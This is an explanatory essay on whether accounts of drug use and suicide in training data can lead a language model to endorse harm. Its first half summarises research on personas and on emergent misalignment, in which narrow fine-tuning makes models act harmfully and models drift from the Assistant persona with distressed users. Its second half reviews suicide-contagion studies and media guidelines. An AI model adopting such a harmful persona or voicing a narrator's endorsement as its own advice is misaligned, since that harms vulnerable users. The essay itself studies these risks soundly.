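# Can accounts of harm in training data become endorsements in what a language model says?

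## How a model could turn a description into a recommendation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web. Those collections include posts in which people describe their own drug use, self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal crises. A model could learn the facts in these posts, the outlook of the people who wrote them, or a tendency to recommend what they describe.

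Someone on a drug forum might write, "I took it on Saturday, felt calm for the first time in months and was exhausted until Tuesday, but it was worth it." A model might learn from this sentence and thousands like it. If a user later asks what people report about the drug, the model might answer that some describe feeling calm and then being exhausted for days. If a novelist asks for a monologue by a character who takes the drug, the model might have the character say the exhaustion was worth it. If someone asks whether to try the drug, the model might reply that the calm is worth a few bad days.

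The first answer uses the account's content, meaning the events, substances, acts and effects it reports. The monologue also reproduces the account's framing, meaning how it presents that content, whether as pleasure, relief, regret, warning, illness or recovery. The narrator could have described the same Saturday and the same exhaustion with regret, ending with "and I wish I hadn't". Only the reply about trying the drug is an endorsement, meaning output in which the model, speaking for itself, recommends, praises or normalises a harmful act. In a chat product, the model speaks for itself as the Assistant, the character in which it normally answers users. These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. An answer that mentions the calm and leaves out the exhaustion doesn't explicitly recommend anything, but its choice of details keeps the narrator's framing, and a reader could fairly take it as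 encouragement.

### What training rewards

Developers build a chat model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers. Post-training includes all the stages that turn the base model into an Assistant. It usually combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

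Pretraining works by lowering a number called the loss. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T (a token is a word or part of a word), *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives it as

L(θ) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1, …, T

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and p for the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next, given everything before it. The loss is small when the model expected the words it then met. Say that after "exhausted until Tuesday, but it was" the model gives "worth" a probability of 0.2. That token adds −log 0.2, about 1.61, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the contribution drops to about 0.69. Now let the narrator write "stupid" in the same place, with the same two probabilities. The loss falls by exactly the same amount. Nothing in the formula records whether anyone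 approves of the narrator's verdict, or whether the verdict is true.

The formula tracks frequency. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) writes the same loss as an average over the whole training collection, and the prediction that minimises it is the share of cases in which each token followed a given string. If seven in ten posts that reach this point continue with "worth", the ideal predictor gives that token a probability of 0.7. The model can learn this as a fact about people who posted on the forum. It also learns from the moderator's warning further down the thread and from the doctor's article that quotes the post, since those are text to predict as well. Disapproval is therefore in the training data wherever somebody wrote it down, but it has no special authority over the words it criticises.

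Supervised fine-tuning "is no different from pre-training", according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), in that the model still predicts the next token. Developers express approval by choosing which answers go into the fine-tuning set, and later through the scores used in reinforcement learning. An account of drug use in the pretraining data has passed through neither of these filters.

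The loss itself could distinguish text the model should imitate from text it should only understand. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) labels every token as risky or not and changes what the risky ones contribute to the loss. In one version a risky token adds nothing to the loss, though the model still reads it as context for the words after it. In the other, training lowers the risky token's probability. The researchers tried both on OLMo 1B, a small open model, during the last four billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing about 5 per cent of those tokens with text from toxic Reddit documents. With the ordinary loss, the model produced clearly more toxic text afterwards. With either altered loss it did not, and its internal states separated toxic from harmless comments better than those of the model trained on the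 same posts with the ordinary loss. The experiment concerns insults on Reddit and a model much smaller than current ones, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere. But it does show that a model can learn to recognise a kind of text without becoming more likely to produce it, and that the ordinary loss does nothing to separate the two.

### Using words and mentioning them

The loss leaves out, among other things, the distinction philosophers of language have long drawn between using a word and mentioning it. A speaker uses a word to talk about the world ("Bananas have a peel") and mentions it to talk about the word itself or about somebody's saying it ("Dan said 'Bananas'"). Both examples come from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which studies people quoting hateful or false claims to rebut them. The forum narrator uses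 the words "it was worth it", while a nurse mentions them when writing that patients often say this and then describing their following month.

The distinction between use and mention separates the two clear cases. The model mentions the claim when it writes "Some users say it was worth it" and uses it when it says "it's worth it" as the Assistant. The monologue is harder to place, because the character uses the words while the model displays them at the novelist's request. Gligorić and colleagues also point out that using words does not always mean sincerely asserting them. The definition of endorsement therefore depends on who is speaking rather than on which words appear.

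In 2024, language software could not reliably distinguish using a statement from mentioning it. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4, then among the best models, mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of rebuttals of hate speech and 23 per cent of rebuttals of misinformation. When it made this mistake, it went on to classify the rebuttal as harmful in about 16 per cent of cases, against under 5 per cent when it got the distinction right. Online writers often omit quotation marks, so the distinction has to be drawn from tone and context. A newer test, *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), hid the slur in 144 Hindi-English messages so that only the surrounding words could show whether the writer was abusing someone or objecting to abuse. The best of several small text classifiers flagged none of the 72 objections as abuse but passed 14 of the 72 abusive messages as harmless. These are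 simple programs, and today's large models would presumably do much better. The cues are there to learn, and learning them helps a model predict text, because what comes next depends on whether the speaker is, for example, a nurse or a narrator.

### A model with two voices

To predict text well, a model therefore has to infer who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) base their account of chatbots on this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic. They argue that predicting a forum thread means simulating its participants, with their goals, dispositions and styles. Pretraining therefore produces many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a persona as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents, such as values and style. On its account,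 post-training instead assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so the Assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain.

This picture has a simple mathematical form. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, treat a model's answer as a weighted mixture of the answers that different personas would give. With a finite list of voices it reads

P(favourable answer | prompt) = Σ P(favourable | voice) × P(voice | prompt), summed over the voices

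where a favourable answer is one that speaks well of taking the drug. Suppose there are just two voices, a forum narrator who speaks well of it with probability 0.8 and a clinician who does so with probability 0.05. All the numbers in this example are invented. If an ordinary question evokes the narrator with probability 0.1, and so the clinician with probability 0.9, the result is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.125.

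If a request for a first-person account evokes the narrator with probability 0.95, it is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.76.

The same model, with the same parameters, is six times as likely to speak well of the drug in response to the second request. Most of those favourable answers are not endorsements, because the model is voicing the narrator, as the user asked. The 0.125 for the first request is more troubling, even though it is small. Nearly two thirds of it (0.08) comes from answers that present a forum user's opinion as the Assistant's advice.

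Real models do shift with the prompt in roughly this way. When Choi and Li put three well-chosen example statements before a question, a chat version of Llama 2 answered as the target persona would in 88 per cent of cases, up from 65.5 per cent without examples. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as each played 275 roles. They found that the main axis of variation ran from ghosts, bards and hermits at one end to consultants, reviewers and the ordinary Assistant at the other, so a clinician is a fair stand-in for the Assistant's usual manner. How-to questions and bounded tasks kept the models near the Assistant's end, while requests to write in a particular voice and emotional disclosures by vulnerable users moved them away from it. The emotional disclosures matter more here, because a person in distress who confides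 in a chatbot has not asked it to play a role. The users in these conversations were simulated, and none of the models was among the strongest of its time, but the drift appeared in all three. The researchers concluded that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

### Which factor does training change?

The formula has two factors, and training on accounts of harm could change either. It could change what a voice says, so that the clinician speaks well of the drug more often. Or it could change which voice answers, so that the narrator answers ordinary questions more often while the clinician stays as cautious as before. The two changes can look identical in the model's answers. In the table below, also invented, each raises the favourable share for an ordinary question from 0.125 to 0.20. The two changes give different shares when the user tells the model to answer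 as a clinician, assuming that the instruction fully succeeds in fixing the voice.

| | Narrator's weight, ordinary question | Clinician's favourable rate | Ordinary question | "Answer as a clinician" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Narrator answers more often | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Clinician's own answers change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

To show that training has changed which persona answers, an experimenter needs evidence that each persona's answers have stayed stable while the mix of personas has shifted. Ideally, there would also be some internal sign that a different persona is active. Research has found such signs in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified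 a pattern of internal activity, the "toxic persona" feature, that pushes a model towards such behaviour when researchers amplify it. In the pretraining text, the same feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that the model learned the persona in pretraining and that fine-tuning made it more active.

If fine-tuning changes the voices themselves, a persona that the prompt holds fixed should give different answers afterwards. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by having models answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times per question. Before fine-tuning, 19 per cent of GPT-4o's answers lay at the extremes of the scale. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 73 per cent did, and repeated answers by the same persona agreed less with each other. After fine-tuning on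 harmless code, the figure was 48 per cent, so part of the change comes from fine-tuning itself. Costa and Vicente think fine-tuning can change both the voices and which voice the model uses, which seems right. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, the Assistant picked up new habits from characters in stories, and an instruction to play another persona altered which habit appeared.

The form of the training text also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated harmful persona features in four open models. They found stories of villains, domination and cruelty. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, but fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs that a language model made from the same material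 did. Either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing could be responsible. For forum posts about drugs, this suggests that a narrator's account may teach a model about the narrator without changing the Assistant much, whereas the same opinions written as replies to a user are closer to examples of how the Assistant should answer. This is tentative because a short fine-tuning run is a poor substitute for pretraining on millions of such posts.

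One objection to this kind of reasoning is that talk of personas can explain almost any result once it is known. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *the persona selection model* argued that if training on insecure code had left models well behaved, defenders of the idea would have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones, and counted the result as a success. A co-author replied that for some findings, the opposite result would have been hard to explain in this way. For instance, models that learned to use archaic bird names also began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and the commenter agreed that this finding was harder to explain away. The objection still has force against loose uses of the idea, but much less against an experimenter who writes down beforehand, as in the table, which numbers should change and which should stay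 the same.

### What research on readers can contribute

Researchers studied how descriptions of harm affect readers long before language models existed. The best-known finding is the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide. This work is relevant to models because a factual summary or fictional monologue written by a model may affect a vulnerable reader even though the model has endorsed nothing. Studies of readers are the only direct evidence of how large such effects are and which framings increase or reduce them. Experimenters can also use these studies to choose which framings to vary in training data.

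Studies of readers cannot show what a model learns from the same texts. A reader brings his own history to a story, perhaps including an illness, and may recognise himself in the person described. Researchers then count what he does afterwards. Training a model, by contrast, adjusts its parameters so that it predicts the next word better. A story of recovery that helps readers might make the Assistant more careful, or the model might mainly learn how people in recovery write. Only experiments on models can show which of these happens.

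## Suicide reports and the suicides that follow them

In Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a young man takes his own life. The book was popular all over Europe, and rumours spread of readers who had imitated his death. Goethe believed them, and wrote of friends who thought they should turn poetry into reality. In *Suicide* (1897), the sociologist Émile Durkheim granted that some people are open to suggestion, but argued that imitation was too rare to change a country's suicide rate. He concluded that stopping newspapers from printing suicide stories would be useless. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reports that the debate rested on impressions until the 1960s.

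The American sociologist David Phillips made the first measurements in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974). He found that suicides in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 1968 rose immediately after newspapers publicised a suicide, and he named this the Werther effect. The rise was larger when a story received more publicity, and it occurred mainly in the area where the story had appeared. A recession could raise suicides in the same month as a famous death, but it would not explain why the rise depended on how much publicity the story received and where it appeared. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended Phillips's data to 1977 and found the rise again, but warned that prominent people may themselves die by suicide more often during downturns, so the economy could cause both the publicised suicides and the rise that follows them.

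### How researchers measure the rise

Researchers can't control which countries hear of a famous person's suicide, so they compare the number of suicides after the news with the number they would have expected without it. The simplest studies use the count from a period before the news as the expected number. Better studies, called interrupted time series, fit a model to years of weekly or monthly counts to capture the long-term trend and seasonal variation, then project the model past the date of the news.

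The result is usually a rate ratio, which is the observed rate divided by the expected rate. If a country would normally have 400 suicides in four weeks and 452 occur, the ratio is 452 / 400 = 1.13, a rise of 13 per cent. A ratio of 1 means no change. Studies also give a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of ratios that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

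*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 such studies with data from 1947 to 2016. In the 14 studies in the main analysis, suicides rose by 13 per cent after media reports of a celebrity's suicide (confidence interval 8 to 18 per cent), with a typical follow-up of four weeks. In the 11 studies that counted deaths by the celebrity's method, as reported in the media, those deaths rose by 30 per cent (18 to 44 per cent). An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies found an increase of 2.6 suicides per million people in the month after a celebrity's suicide.

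Five further studies counted every article about suicide, whether it concerned a celebrity, another person or the subject in general. The ratio was 1.002 for each additional article, with an interval from 0.997 to 1.008. This does not show that ordinary coverage is harmless, because the ratio is per article and the typical study followed suicides for only a day. Fifty extra articles at 1.002 each would compound to a rise of about 10 per cent, and the interval is also consistent with a fall or a much larger rise. These studies also counted reports of deaths together with articles that may protect readers.

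The 13 per cent is probably a little high. Celebrity studies with results close to zero seem to be missing from the literature, perhaps because nobody published them. The estimated rise fell to 10 per cent when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added studies of lower quality, and also when they kept only one of three studies about the same death. Suicides rose by 17 per cent in studies of entertainers and by 8 per cent in studies of other celebrities.

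### One death, four countries

The suicide of the American actor and comedian Robin Williams in August 2014 appeared three times in the meta-analysis. Media worldwide covered it heavily. Studies in the United States, Canada and Australia each found about 10 per cent more suicides than expected in the period afterwards.

Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, repeated the analysis for a fourth population. They fitted a model to monthly suicide counts from January 2000 to July 2014. The model predicted 1,949 suicides from August to December 2014, and 2,051 occurred, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only October's count exceeded its predicted range, and there had been a similar spike the previous October.

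Pitman and colleagues call their finding an outlier, but it differs from other findings more in statistical significance than in size. The observed number of suicides is 5 per cent above the expected number, which is consistent with either no effect or an effect somewhat smaller than the American one.

If the British response really was weaker, the reason is unclear. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where his film *Mrs Doubtfire* earned 55 cents per inhabitant, against 84 cents in the United States and Canada. British newspapers may have shown more restraint, but other British journalists criticised them sharply at the time, and suicides rose in Canada and Australia even though efforts to improve reporting there had succeeded. Middle-aged men may also have had better support, since people in their forties were the only age group with fewer suicides than the model predicted.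 Pitman and colleagues offer these explanations as speculation. They did not analyse what British media had written, so this case doesn't show whether framing made a difference.

### Are the famous cases typical?

A researcher who studies a single celebrity suicide will probably choose one that seemed to lead to others. Fu and Chan (2013), in *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, tried to avoid this bias. They searched the archives of Korean broadcasters and newspapers for suicides of entertainers between 2003 and 2009, and found thirteen. Three occurred in the same week and were counted as one incident, which left eleven to analyse. Suicides rose significantly after only three of the eleven.

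Korea averaged about 235 suicides a week in those years. In the first week after the three incidents, there were an estimated 65, 51 and 149 extra deaths respectively. The estimates for the other eight range from 36 fewer deaths to 38 more, and average close to zero. The mean across all eleven is about 25 extra deaths, or 11 per cent, close to the meta-analysis result. A few very large rises produce most of that mean, so it may be about right overall but describe hardly any of the individual incidents.

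The volume of coverage explains part of the difference. Four incidents drew fewer than 150 news stories in the following week, and no significant rise in suicides followed any of them. Six drew more than 700, and a significant rise followed three of these. No significant rise followed the most heavily covered death, which drew 2,526 stories. Wide coverage therefore looks more like a precondition than a sufficient cause. Fu and Chan suggest that one celebrity's death can weaken the effect of the next, and that some deaths had negative connotations that discouraged imitation. The second suggestion concerns framing, which they did not measure.

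Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily suicide figures for Korea from 2005 to 2018. They chose thirteen celebrity suicides that had each drawn more than 300 news reports, so we can infer little from their results about suicides that got less coverage. Suicides showed no notable change in the ten days before the news and averaged 19 per cent above the expected level in the ten days after it. Ha and Yang then ran the same analysis on celebrities who had died of illness or in accidents. Suicides did not rise after those deaths (the ratio was 0.97), so grief for a celebrity is not enough to explain the increase. The business cycle doesn't explain it either, because the analysis controlled for share prices, unemployment and growth, and a recession would not produce a rise timed to the news.

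These are all ecological studies, which compare totals for whole populations, so they cannot show that the people who died had seen the coverage. In *The Media Response*, Platt criticised Phillips's methods and proposed studying small numbers of people in detail instead. Ha and Yang found that the rise was greatest among the young and among people of the same sex as the celebrity. This comes a little closer to individuals, but it still cannot connect a particular reader with a particular report.

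Counting studies for and against doesn't settle whether suicide reports lead to more suicides, because the tally depends on which studies a reviewer includes. Domaradzki classified 98 original studies and found that 69 reported a harmful effect, 16 no effect, 4 a protective effect and 9 mixed results. An older meta-analysis of 55 studies, which did not assess their quality, found a Werther effect in only 36 per cent. A better test is whether the association between reports and later suicides behaves as a causal effect would. *Suicide and the news and information media* (2018) applies this test to 56 studies of newspapers and finds the association consistent across methods and stronger where coverage was heavier.

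The 31-study meta-analysis lists its inability to test causality as a limitation. For widely covered celebrity suicides, though, the most plausible explanation for the rise in suicides is that the coverage caused it. Any other factor would have to begin within a day or so of the news, affect people of the celebrity's sex most, and be absent when celebrities die of other causes. The case that ordinary suicide reports cause further suicides is much weaker.

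### Stories of death and stories of survival

The studies above mostly measure whether and how much the media covered a death. Suicide-prevention organisations criticised how the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* (2017) told the story of a 17-year-old girl's suicide. They objected that it presented asking for help as futile and suggested that a suicide might have good effects on other people.

*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) covers twelve before-and-after studies of fiction. Six counted suicides, but only two of these were good enough for the main analysis, and both were about *13 Reasons Why*. One followed young people in the United States for three months after the show's release, and the other followed young people in Canada for nine months. Their combined rate ratio is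 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27). Two studies of suicide attempts give a combined ratio of 1.33, but the interval (0.84 to 2.09) is too wide to tell whether attempts rose or fell.

An earlier meta-analysis had found no evidence that fiction leads to imitation. The 2021 team replied that the meta-analysis had mixed laboratory experiments with population studies, and deaths with symptoms of depression, and had left out several key studies. These criticisms are fair, but two studies of one series don't show that fiction in general is harmful. They also can't separate the effect of the series' message from the effect of an explicit scene that Netflix later removed.

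The idea that some stories might protect people is more recent. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010) called it the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. Papageno is suicidal because he fears he has lost the woman he loves, until three boys remind him of other ways to cope.

The team collected 497 articles about suicide from Austria's eleven largest national newspapers in the first half of 2005. They coded each article for features that media guidelines described as harmful or protective. They then assigned it to the region where more than a tenth of the population would have been exposed to it, and compared the suicide rate there in the week from publication with the rate two weeks earlier. They used a statistical procedure to sort the articles into four classes. Suicide rates tended to fall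 after articles about people who had got through a crisis without suicidal behaviour, and to rise after articles built around expert opinion and after those built around statistics.

That last result conflicts with guidelines of the time, which listed expert opinion and statistics as protective. Articles in which a psychiatrist warns against suicide are about as disapproving as coverage can be, yet they were associated with more deaths. Newspapers may turn to experts after a death that has already attracted attention, so that the death rather than the expert accounts for the rise. The associations are also weak. Repeated reporting of the same suicide, one of the features linked to a rise, had a correlation of 0.12 with the change in the suicide rate, which corresponds to less than 2 per cent of the variation. Because so many features were tested, some of the links may be due to chance.

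Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, focused on the type of story. They used 6,367 articles about suicide from the Toronto media market between 2011 and 2014, and the coroner's records for the city. They counted an article as a Werther narrative if it described a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide along with the method, and 2,882 articles did. They counted an article as a Papageno narrative if it contained something protective, such as a message of hope, an example of a crisis that ended well or information about where to get help, and mentioned no suicide or attempt. Only 355 articles met these conditions.

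The team compared the number of suicides in the week before publication with the number in each of the four weeks after it. The number rose or levelled off after Werther narratives, fell after Papageno narratives, and barely changed after the remaining 3,130 articles. Hawley and colleagues had predicted this pattern.

The study by Hawley and colleagues is weaker evidence that framing matters than its title suggests. They had to assemble their narrative types from codes that an earlier study had given to individual pieces of content. As a result, the two types differ in what happens as well as in how the journalist presents it, since somebody dies in every Werther narrative and in no Papageno narrative. A report on a celebrity's suicide counts as a Werther narrative whether it treats the death as inevitable or as a missed chance to help. Hawley and colleagues think the difference between those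 two treatments could matter, but they could not test this.

The 6,367 articles also make the evidence look larger than it is, because they cover only about 200 weeks in one city. About 30 appeared in an average week, and the analysis treated each as a separate event even though articles from the same week share almost the same suicide counts. The apparent effect was strongest in the fourth week after publication, which the researchers concede could be due to chance.

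### Trials of survivors' stories

Randomised trials give firmer evidence of protective effects, because chance determines who sees the story. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (2021), Braun, Till and colleagues assigned 299 people aged 14 to 19 to watch either a video about a boy who got help for his suicidal thoughts or one unrelated to mental health. Those who saw the boy's story had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards and were more willing to seek help, according to the summary in *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* (2025).

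*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) draws on individual data from eight trials with 2,350 participants. Four of the trials had found some improvement in suicidal thoughts, and the other four had found no significant change. The main analysis pooled six trials and included only participants who were already vulnerable to suicide, 569 of whom completed the follow-up. Those who had received a story of hope and recovery scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on suicidal thoughts than those who had not (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39), or about 2 points on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10. Four trials measured attitudes to seeking help and together showed no clear effect.

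The improvement is small, but it matters because it appeared in vulnerable people, the group a story about suicide might be expected to harm. The researchers chose to focus on this group after registering their plan, which makes the result a little less secure. The follow-up lasted four weeks at most, and the Swedish public health agency Folkhälsomyndigheten notes that six of the eight trials took place in Austria and two in Australia. The trials measured suicidal thoughts, so the evidence that suicides fall after such stories still comes from studies like those from Austria and Toronto.

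*Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports a similar experiment with influencers' posts about hope, healing and recovery. Suicidal thoughts declined, especially among people who had more of them at the start, and the intention to seek help increased. Findings about the intention to seek help need a good control group. *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* describes an Australian study in which men became more willing to seek help after a music video called "Boys Don't Cry", but also after an excerpt from a documentary about a man learning table tennis.

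The 2022 meta-analysis included only trials whose control group saw nothing about suicide. Its results show that a story about a suicidal crisis need not do harm when the framing is hopeful, but not whether a hopeful account is better than a despairing account of the same crisis. That comparison matters for training data because a developer who rewrites a forum post before training would keep the events and change only the narrator's judgement of them. For human readers, the evidence that this change alone helps is indirect.

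### Three ways a report could lead to imitation

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues propose three mechanisms in their review of news reports. Readers may identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as an acceptable way of coping, or learn about a method. The same mechanisms could apply to accounts of other harms, including drug use.

Readers can identify with a person who died by suicide because of a report's content or its framing. Researchers distinguish horizontal identification, with someone of the same age or sex, from vertical identification, with someone the reader admires. Even a plain report contains the person's age, sex and fame, and population studies have measured these facts. The larger rises in suicide after the deaths of entertainers and of celebrities of the reader's own sex are therefore mainly evidence for the effect of content. A writer can also influence identification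 through framing, by making the person more or less sympathetic. In the laboratory experiment *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (2015), suicidal tendencies rose among more vulnerable viewers of a film that ended in suicide, particularly if they identified with the character who died. Less vulnerable viewers reacted more with emotion.

Normalisation works mainly through framing, and of the three mechanisms it comes closest to endorsement. An account that presents suicide as an understandable answer to a problem may lead readers to see it that way. Critics of *13 Reasons Why* largely objected to it on these grounds. There is little direct evidence of this effect, because studies that count deaths don't measure what readers have come to regard as acceptable. A report can also normalise an act that its writer doesn't approve of. In the Austrian study, references to a suicide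 epidemic were associated with rising suicide rates, although journalists who write of an epidemic presumably mean to alarm people.

Readers can learn about a method from a report whatever the writer's attitude, so even a disapproving report could do harm in this way. The main evidence is the 30 per cent rise in deaths by the reported method, compared with 13 per cent for all suicides. In principle, people who would have died anyway might have changed methods. In the Korean incident with the largest rise, however, Fu and Chan estimated that 121 of the 149 extra deaths involved the same method, and deaths by other methods did not fall, so the same-method deaths seem to have been additional, at least in that incident.

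Even so, suicides can rise when reports leave out the method. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The Werther effect following the suicides of three korean celebrities (2017–2018)*, studied the deaths of three popular singers, two of them in the autumn of 2019. By then Korea had tightened its reporting guidelines, and 99.6 per cent of media reports on those two deaths left out the method. Suicides were 17 per cent above the usual level in the first week after the October death. Kim and colleagues report peaks of 30 per cent after that death and 28 per cent after the one in November, but the two peaks cover almost the same week in December, so they are not independent findings.

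The rises in suicides in Korea were smaller than those in earlier Korean studies, as one would expect if leaving out the method helps. The singers' fame and the volume of coverage also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction came from the guidelines. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) examines that question across countries.

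## Media guidelines on suicide and the evidence that they work

The World Health Organization (WHO) first issued advice for journalists who report on suicide in 2000. It prepared the fourth and current edition, *Preventing suicide* (2023), with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), whose *Suicide and The Role of The Media* (2026) still directs journalists to it. The advice has fourteen headings, six beginning with "do" and eight with "don't", and most of them fall into four groups.

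| Group | What WHO asks of journalists | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out content | Omit the method, the place, images and recordings of the scene, and the details of a suicide note | Counts of suicides after reports with such details |
| Change the framing | Don't glorify, romanticise or normalise suicide, sensationalise it in headlines or reduce it to one cause | Mostly expert agreement |
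| Add something | Include sources of help, accurate facts and stories of people who coped | Randomised trials for stories of coping, much less for the rest |
| Reduce prominence | Don't lead with the story or repeat it needlessly | Counts of suicides after heavier and lighter coverage |

WHO's advice on reporting celebrity suicides falls into several groups. It asks journalists to leave out the method and place, write mainly about the person's life, and present the death as a preventable tragedy. Two other headings, on interviewing bereaved people and on journalists' own distress, are more about how reporters work than what they print.

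Some of the advice on framing is about word choice. WHO prefers "increasing suicide rates" to "suicide epidemic", and rejects "successful suicide" because it implies that death is a desirable outcome. It also rejects "committed suicide" because the phrase suggests a crime and adds to the stigma that bereaved families face. That would be a reason to avoid the phrase even if it had no effect on the number of suicides.

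WHO also advises against articles that list myths about suicide and correct them, because readers tend to remember the myth and forget the correction. A journalist may therefore spread a false claim even while correcting it.

### What supports each kind of advice

One reason to leave out the method is that deaths by the reported method rise more than suicides in general (30 against 13 per cent after celebrity suicides). Domaradzki describes a British study which found that self-harm of the kind shown in a television drama rose by 17 per cent in the week after the broadcast. Of the patients, 20 per cent said the programme had influenced their decision, and 17 per cent said it had influenced their choice of method. People may misjudge their own motives, but these answers link individual viewers to the programme.

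*How does news coverage of suicide affect suicidal behaviour at a high-frequency location?* followed one site for seven years. Suspected suicides there increased slightly after news coverage, usually within a day or two, and particularly when the coverage gave the method or the place. All the correlations were below 0.3, so coverage accounts for less than 9 per cent of the variation in incidents.

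The effect of prominence is harder to separate from the effect of content. WHO cites a case-control study of teenage suicide clusters in the United States between 1988 and 1996. Newspapers had often covered the first death in a cluster prominently, with the word "suicide" or the method in the headline, and had printed details such as the person's name. Editors probably give front-page stories more space and detail, so it is difficult to tell which of these features caused the harm.

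Framing has the weakest support of the four groups. WHO warns that stories which glorify a death or repeat myths are more likely to lead to imitation. In an Australian study it cites, suicides increased after repeated stories that both reported methods and reinforced misconceptions, a combination of content and framing. WHO supports its advice against single causes with a plausible argument but no measurement: a reader who has just been through a divorce may identify with someone who supposedly died because of one. In 2010, *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, which named the Papageno effect, reported that nobody had yet tested most of the recommendations in media guidelines. None of the studies WHO describes in 2023 keeps the facts of a death constant while varying only how the journalist presents them.

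The trials described in the previous section support the use of stories of coping. WHO also cites a song by the American rapper Logic. Its title was the phone number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. During the 34 days when the song drew most public attention, the Lifeline received over 9,000 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9 per cent, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5 per cent. The song offers listeners both hope and a number to call, so we can't tell from this result which of the two mattered.

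WHO still advises journalists to educate readers with facts, despite the Austrian finding on articles built around statistics or expert opinion. But it warns that flooding a community with reports about suicide can do harm even when they are educational.

### The Vienna underground

The classic evidence that guidelines reduce suicides comes from Vienna. The first parts of the city's underground opened in 1978. Suicides on the underground rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. A working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention drew up guidelines and took them to the press in mid-1987. According to *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994), the press agreed after discussions not to report suicides.

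Suicides on the underground fell by 75 per cent in the second half of 1987 and stayed at the lower level for five years. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck (1998), in *Preventing suicide by influencing mass-media reporting*, counted suicides and attempts together and found a fall of more than 80 per cent between the two halves of the year. The current Austrian guideline, *Leitfaden zur Berichterstattung über Suizid* (Tomandl, Kapitany and colleagues, 2025), reports that the numbers have remained low although the network now has more stations and passengers.

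The fall coincided with the guidelines, but the working group had stepped in because the numbers were unusually high. Half-yearly counts for one city's underground are bound to be small, and small counts tend to drop after a peak whatever anyone does. Chance could explain one low half-year this way, but hardly several low years. A lasting change on the underground itself could explain several low years, and the researchers had no comparison city with a similar problem and unchanged press coverage.

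Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr raise a different objection in *News for life*. They point out that Etzersdorfer and Sonneck never analysed the newspapers systematically and relied on their own impression that coverage had improved. The criticism of the 1998 paper is fair, but other work on Vienna partly supplies the missing analysis. Sonneck's evidence in *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)* included every article on a suicide in the two largest Austrian daily newspapers. He concluded that if press reports influence suicides at all, the influence is substantial only for particular methods.

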